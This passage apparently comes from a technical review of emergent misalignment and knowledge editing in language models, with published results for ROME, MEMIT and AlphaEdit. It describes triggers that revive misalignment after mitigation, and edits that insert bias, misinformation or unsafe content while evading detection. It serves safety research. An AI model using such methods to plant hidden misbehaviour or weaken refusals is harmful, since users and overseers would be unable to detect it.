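- A KL penalty discourages the model from departing from the original model's predictions on the training examples.
- Preventative steering, which Tang and colleagues also tested, here uses a vector for an evil character.
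- Inoculation prompting trains with the system prompt "You are an evil, malicious assistant", then removes the prompt.
- Mixing adds ordinary helpful conversations equal to 5% of the training data.

The best version of mixing chooses conversations that misaligned models predict badly. For each answer it compares the average loss per token L in models that are already misaligned with the loss in the aligned model:

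score = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

The small constant ε keeps unusually easy answers from dominating. The program picks the highest-scoring conversations but leaves out refusals, because including them had made the trained models less coherent. The table shows the published results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the code, legal, medical and security datasets.

| Method | Misaligned on open-ended questions | Misaligned on the training task | Incoherent on open-ended questions |
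|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Random mixing | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Selected mixing | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

Only mixing nearly eliminated the broad misalignment while the model still learned the narrow task in full. The KL penalty and preventative steering suppressed much of the narrow behaviour too. Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether the methods interfered with harmless tasks. When they redefined arithmetic symbols and trained the model on the new meanings, it solved 30% to 38% of the problems after ordinary training but at most 1% with the KL penalty. The penalty did not hurt performance on questions in Faroese, which suggests that it mainly blocks tasks that contradict what the model has already learned. Preventative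 steering failed in reinforcement learning on grade-school maths. Ordinary training raised accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%, but accuracy fell to 38.3% when the evil vector was applied at full strength during training.

These tests used Betley's eight questions in three formats each, so they may miss misalignment that appears only with a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues showed with their Python-string prompt that mixing can leave such triggers in place. They found the same pattern in GPT-4o even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with an evil system prompt, even the harmless prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back misaligned answers.

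In the earlier example, including a few harmless money questions in the training data would teach the adapter not to change the model's answers to such questions, but would teach it nothing about prompts that look like code.

Developers can also repair a misaligned model with more training. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Afterwards, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, even with the Python prompt. Askin and colleagues found that training on good examples from almost any of their 12 combinations of topic and task brought misalignment close to zero, whichever combination had caused it.

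Such repairs may not last, and misalignment that has been confined to one topic may spread again. Soligo and colleagues (2026) confined it with a KL penalty, but it spread again after a little training without the penalty. Rao and colleagues realigned their model with about 40 examples of good financial advice, but bad advice misaligned it again when they matched the good and bad answers for length. The model had at first seemed to resist further bad training, when the good answers were much longer than the bad ones.

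## Rewriting single facts in the weights

In narrow training, gradient descent determines which inputs an update affects. A knowledge edit instead uses a formula designed to replace one stored fact while affecting other inputs as little as possible. Of all weight updates, it should be the most likely to change only what was intended.

### How a rank-one edit works

Researchers write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Eiffel Tower", "is located in" and "Paris". An edit changes the lookup that takes place at the last token of the subject's name. The vector k that enters the MLP's last matrix, W, is called the key, and the output Wk is called the value.

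Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the ROME method in 2022. It edits W in a single layer. A search first finds a value v* that makes the model give the new answer, and the program then replaces W with

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here k* is the key of the edited subject, and C is the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output moves in the same direction, by this share of the full change:

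share = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Suppose C is the identity matrix and k* = (1, 0). The share of the change that an input receives is then the first entry of its key k, so an unrelated input with key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome can therefore spill over and push another subject towards Rome, because the two keys overlap.

A realistic C reduces the problem for common inputs but can worsen it for rare ones. If ordinary text often produces keys like (0.6, 0.8), C might have the rows (0.46, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.74). The share for (0.6, 0.8) then falls to 8%, but the share for (0.6, −0.8), which ordinary text rarely produces, rises from 60% to 112%.

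MEMIT, which Meng's group published in 2023, edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It balances storing the new facts against preserving the old ones.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces this balance with the same null-space constraint that GuardSpace puts on adapters. The protected inputs are the keys of facts the model should keep, typically 100,000 from Wikipedia, instead of harmful prompts.

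In the example, preserving (0.6, 0.8) leaves only the direction (0.8, −0.6) for the edit. To give k* its full new value, the edit must change the output for an input x in proportion to (1, −0.75)ᵀx. The table compares the three versions without the extra terms AlphaEdit uses to limit the size of the change and protect earlier edits.

| Input | C = identity | C from ordinary text | Null-space edit |
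|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| (0.6, 0.8), a common input | 60% | 8% | 0% |
| (0.6, −0.8), a rare input | 60% | 112% | 120% |

As with GuardSpace, the guarantee is approximate and covers only the sampled inputs. Wikipedia facts are very different from a harmful request inside a chat template. If such requests produce keys outside the sample, the guarantee doesn't protect refusal, and the method could even make refusal more vulnerable.

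AlphaEdit still works much better than its predecessors. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, then tested whether the model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one. It did for 98.9% of edits with AlphaEdit, 65.7% with MEMIT and 64.4% with ROME, where chance would give 50%. On facts about similar subjects, the model scored 89.5% before editing, 67.9% after AlphaEdit and 51.6% after MEMIT. The projection therefore reduced the damage to neighbouring facts, but much of it remained.

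### What the side-effect tests measure

Early benchmarks tested for damage close to the edited fact. CounterFact, which Meng's group built for ROME, tests the model on subjects that share a property with the edited one. For example, after an edit that moves Paris out of France, the model should still place Marseille in France. ZsRE, an older set of questions, pairs each edit with an unrelated question.

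Later tests cover the logical consequences of a fact. If an edit gives a country a new head of state, the model's answer about where the country's head of state was born should change too. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two such benchmarks. RippleEdits tests whether an edit carries over to related facts, and MQuAKE contains questions that require chaining several facts. Other researchers added tests of general ability and, more recently, of bias and safety.

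The older tests also overstated how well edits worked. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied six editing methods to questions that three models had got wrong. The edits succeeded 95.6% of the time on average under the usual evaluation, but 38.9% of the time when the models had to answer normally.

Two shortcuts in the usual evaluation caused most of the gap. First, the model is fed the correct answer one token at a time, and each prediction is checked separately. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model would have begun with another name, it is given "Horacio" anyway and gets credit for predicting "Coppola". Second, the output is cut to the length of the correct answer, which hides cases where the model gives the right name and then contradicts itself.

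In these experiments, a single edit had only small side effects on unrelated questions. Repeated editing worked much less well, and the average success rate under realistic conditions fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits in a row.

### When general ability collapses

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how the rest of a model changes as edits accumulate. Most work on editing at the time focused on whether edits succeeded and left nearby facts alone. The researchers edited Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each in a base and a chat version, as well as GPT-2 XL and six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They applied edits one after another from CounterFact, a dataset that replaces true facts with false ones.

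Their main results cover six methods. ROME, MEMIT and the related method PMET compute changes to MLP matrices. KN changes individual neurons that seem to hold a fact, MEND trains a second network to propose the weight change, and GRACE stores edits in an added module. The table shows MMLU accuracy for the base version of Llama-2-7B, which scored 45.9% before editing. A dash means the researchers published no result.

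| Method | 10 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 45.7% | 27.0% | 0.1% | – | – |
| MEMIT | 45.7% | 45.7% | 44.3% | 0% | 0% |
| PMET | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.6% | 45.7% |
| MEND | 45.7% | 45.9% | 45.8% | 45.8% | 45.7% |
| GRACE | 42.7% | 24.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A score of zero, far below what guessing would score, means the model no longer produces usable answers. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models replied to everything with empty text or random characters.

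The point of collapse depends on the model as well as the method. PMET left Llama-2 intact after 1,000 edits but reduced the score of the base version of Mistral to zero after 20. The steady scores of PMET and MEND are also hard to interpret, because Li and colleagues did not check whether the edits had worked, and an edit that changes nothing would look safe. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, MEND seriously damaged Llama-3-8B, whose accuracy on the edited ZsRE questions fell from 37.0% to 0.9% after 2,000 edits.

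Li and colleagues also conclude that chat models and larger models withstand editing better, but their figures support this only weakly. After 100 edits with MEMIT, Mistral's chat version scored zero on MMLU, while its base version scored 24.6%. After editing with ROME, the published scores for the base and chat versions of Llama-2 differ by less than 0.3 points on nearly every test, although the unedited versions differ by six points in mathematics, so the researchers may have tested the same version twice. Ten ROME edits left the one-billion-parameter Pythia model at 25.5% on MMLU but cut the 12-billion-parameter model's score from 26.2% to 2.6%.

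### Safety after a few dozen edits

In the same study, Li and colleagues conclude that even dozens of edits compromise safety. They tested this with multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and with ToxiGen, where the model decides whether a statement is hateful. The table gives Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy on each.

| Edits | ROME: TruthfulQA / ToxiGen | MEMIT: TruthfulQA / ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
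| 0 | 30.2% / 51.8% | 30.2% / 51.8% |
| 10 | 29.6% / 50.8% | 29.3% / 51.5% |
| 20 | 29.1% / 48.7% | 30.0% / 50.2% |
| 50 | 25.0% / 49.6% | 28.2% / 51.5% |
| 100 | 29.7% / 51.4% | 24.7% / 49.0% |

After 20 ROME edits, the model gets nine fewer of the 817 TruthfulQA questions right and 29 fewer of the 940 ToxiGen statements. Its ToxiGen score was already close to chance before any edit. Models broken by KN edits often scored either 43.3% or 56.7% on ToxiGen, which add up to 100%, as expected if a broken model gives the same answer every time. After 100 ROME edits the scores recover, but the researchers attribute this to disruption of the model's knowledge, so a higher score doesn't mean a safer model.

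MEMIT provides the best evidence of damage to honesty. After 100 edits, the chat model's MMLU score fell only from 45.2% to 44.9%, but its TruthfulQA score fell by 5.5 points. Since every edit taught the model something false, the drop could come from the content of the edits rather than from changing the weights. A run with 100 true corrections would separate the two explanations. Neither test includes requests the model should refuse, so the study doesn't establish whether refusals weakened.

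Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, did test refusals. They confirmed AlphaEdit's main results at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new object only 48% to 49% of the time. Llama-3-8B's score on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound unsafe, held steady until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. The other three models' scores dropped at first, if at all, and then changed little, but two of those models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, never had safety training.

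Llama got much worse at other tasks when it lost its refusals. Its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, and its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1. The researchers also found that edited models wrote incoherent text, though a fault in the published code may have contributed. Their XSTest score combines safe and unsafe prompts, so we can't tell from it whether Llama refused too little, refused too much or wrote nonsense.

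Neither study shows whether a few dozen harmless corrections weaken refusals in a model that otherwise still works. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) uses a more suitable measure, the attack success rate on harmful requests, but only to test its own safety method on a Llama-2 chat model edited with ROME. Mao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which editing a few responses increased harmful output.

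### Bias and reasoning after a single edit

A single edit can change a model's answers about people without affecting its exam results. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, deliberately inserted one stereotyped statement into a model and tested it on BBQ, a set of questions about people in which the right answer is often that there isn't enough information. In Llama-3-8B, a ROME edit about gender also raised the bias score for most other categories, including race, religion and sexual orientation. Changing the weights, with ROME or by fine-tuning one layer, had a much larger effect than putting the statement in the prompt.

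These edits barely changed scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions was 62.4% before editing and 62.0% after a biased edit with ROME.

The bias score may exaggerate how far prejudice spread, because it counts every answer in which the model names a person or group instead of expressing uncertainty. An edit that teaches the model to name someone in one uncertain case could make it do so in others, whether or not the answer fits a stereotype. Chen and colleagues also edited harmless facts, but compared those models only on general ability. Measuring bias after a harmless edit of the same form and size would show how much of the increase comes from the stereotype, much as a random vector serves as a control in steering experiments.

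In May 2026, Mao and colleagues broadened the question to edits that insert misinformation, bias or unsafe content. When ROME inserted false facts, only 41.7% of answers to unrelated questions stayed the same in Llama-3-8B, 50.3% in Mistral-7B and 41.5% in Qwen2.5-7B. These side effects look far worse than the small ones Yang and colleagues saw after single edits, probably because the two groups chose different unrelated questions.

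The models also reasoned poorly with the edited facts. Llama recalled 100% of the facts that ROME had inserted, but its accuracy on multi-step questions that depend on those facts rose only from 15.6% to 21.0%. Qwen's rose from 16.7% to 18.3%. ROME's edits thus disturbed unrelated answers but left most consequences of the new fact unchanged.

WISE, which keeps edits in a separate memory, did much better in these tests. In Llama, it left all unrelated answers unchanged and raised accuracy on multi-step questions from 13.3% to 47.9%. But when Yang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer normally, WISE succeeded on only 12.1% of their new questions, so its advantage may depend on how the answers are evaluated.

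Mao and colleagues likewise report that general ability stayed almost the same, and conclude that malicious edits are hard to detect. Their results for biased edits match Chen and colleagues' exactly, so they aren't an independent measurement. Both papers report that unedited Llama-3-8B scored 99.6% on grade-school mathematics, which is implausibly high for that model. The evidence that general ability stayed almost the same is therefore stronger for the knowledge tests than for the reasoning tests.

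### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

ROME's choice of which layers to edit is based on a method called causal tracing. This method records the model's activations on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". It then adds random noise to the subject's embeddings, which in this example cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%, and copies the original activations back at one place at a time. If the probability recovers, that place carried the fact. On average the strongest recovery came in early to middle layers, so ROME edits layer 6 of the 28 in GPT-J.

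Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one and edited it at nine layers. Facts with stronger traces at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit there, with a correlation of −0.13, and at most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

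Those two percentages overstate the case. ROME succeeded almost completely at every tested layer except the last, with average scores above 96%, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues' other experiments are more convincing because they covered four editing methods and several goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing also failed to predict how well an edit left neighbouring facts unchanged, which directly measures spillover.

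They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. A large enough addition to the residual stream pointing to Rome could outweigh several smaller ones pointing to Paris, whichever layers those come from. They admit that this leaves a puzzle. Swapping a transformer's layers usually ruins the model, so where information enters must matter somehow.

The failure at the last layer probably has a simpler explanation. ROME changes the value at the subject's last token, but the model often predicts the answer at a later token, and no attention layer comes after the last layer to carry the change there.

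The architecture can matter as much as the layer. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit worked in Qwen2.5-3B, reaching 99.8%, but reached only 45.3% in Gemma-2-2B. They suspect the cause is a normalisation step that Gemma 2 applies to the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. The editing formula assumes that the new value enters the stream unaltered.

Hase and colleagues studied short factual prompts in two older models of at most 6 billion parameters. They see some value in causal tracing, which helped reveal that MLPs at the subject's last token matter for recalling facts. Edits aimed at that token also work better on average. But causal tracing did not reveal the best layer to edit for a particular fact.

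The distinction matters for safety because *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) places refusal in the MLP layers and the middle blocks of the network, close to where fact edits usually act. Hase and colleagues' result is a reason to test whether edits elsewhere spare refusals rather than assume it, since an edit in one layer can override information from another. A developer could make the same edit at several layers, adjust the edits so that they change the fact equally well, and measure refusals after each one. Arditi and colleagues chose their refusal direction by a similar search across layers.
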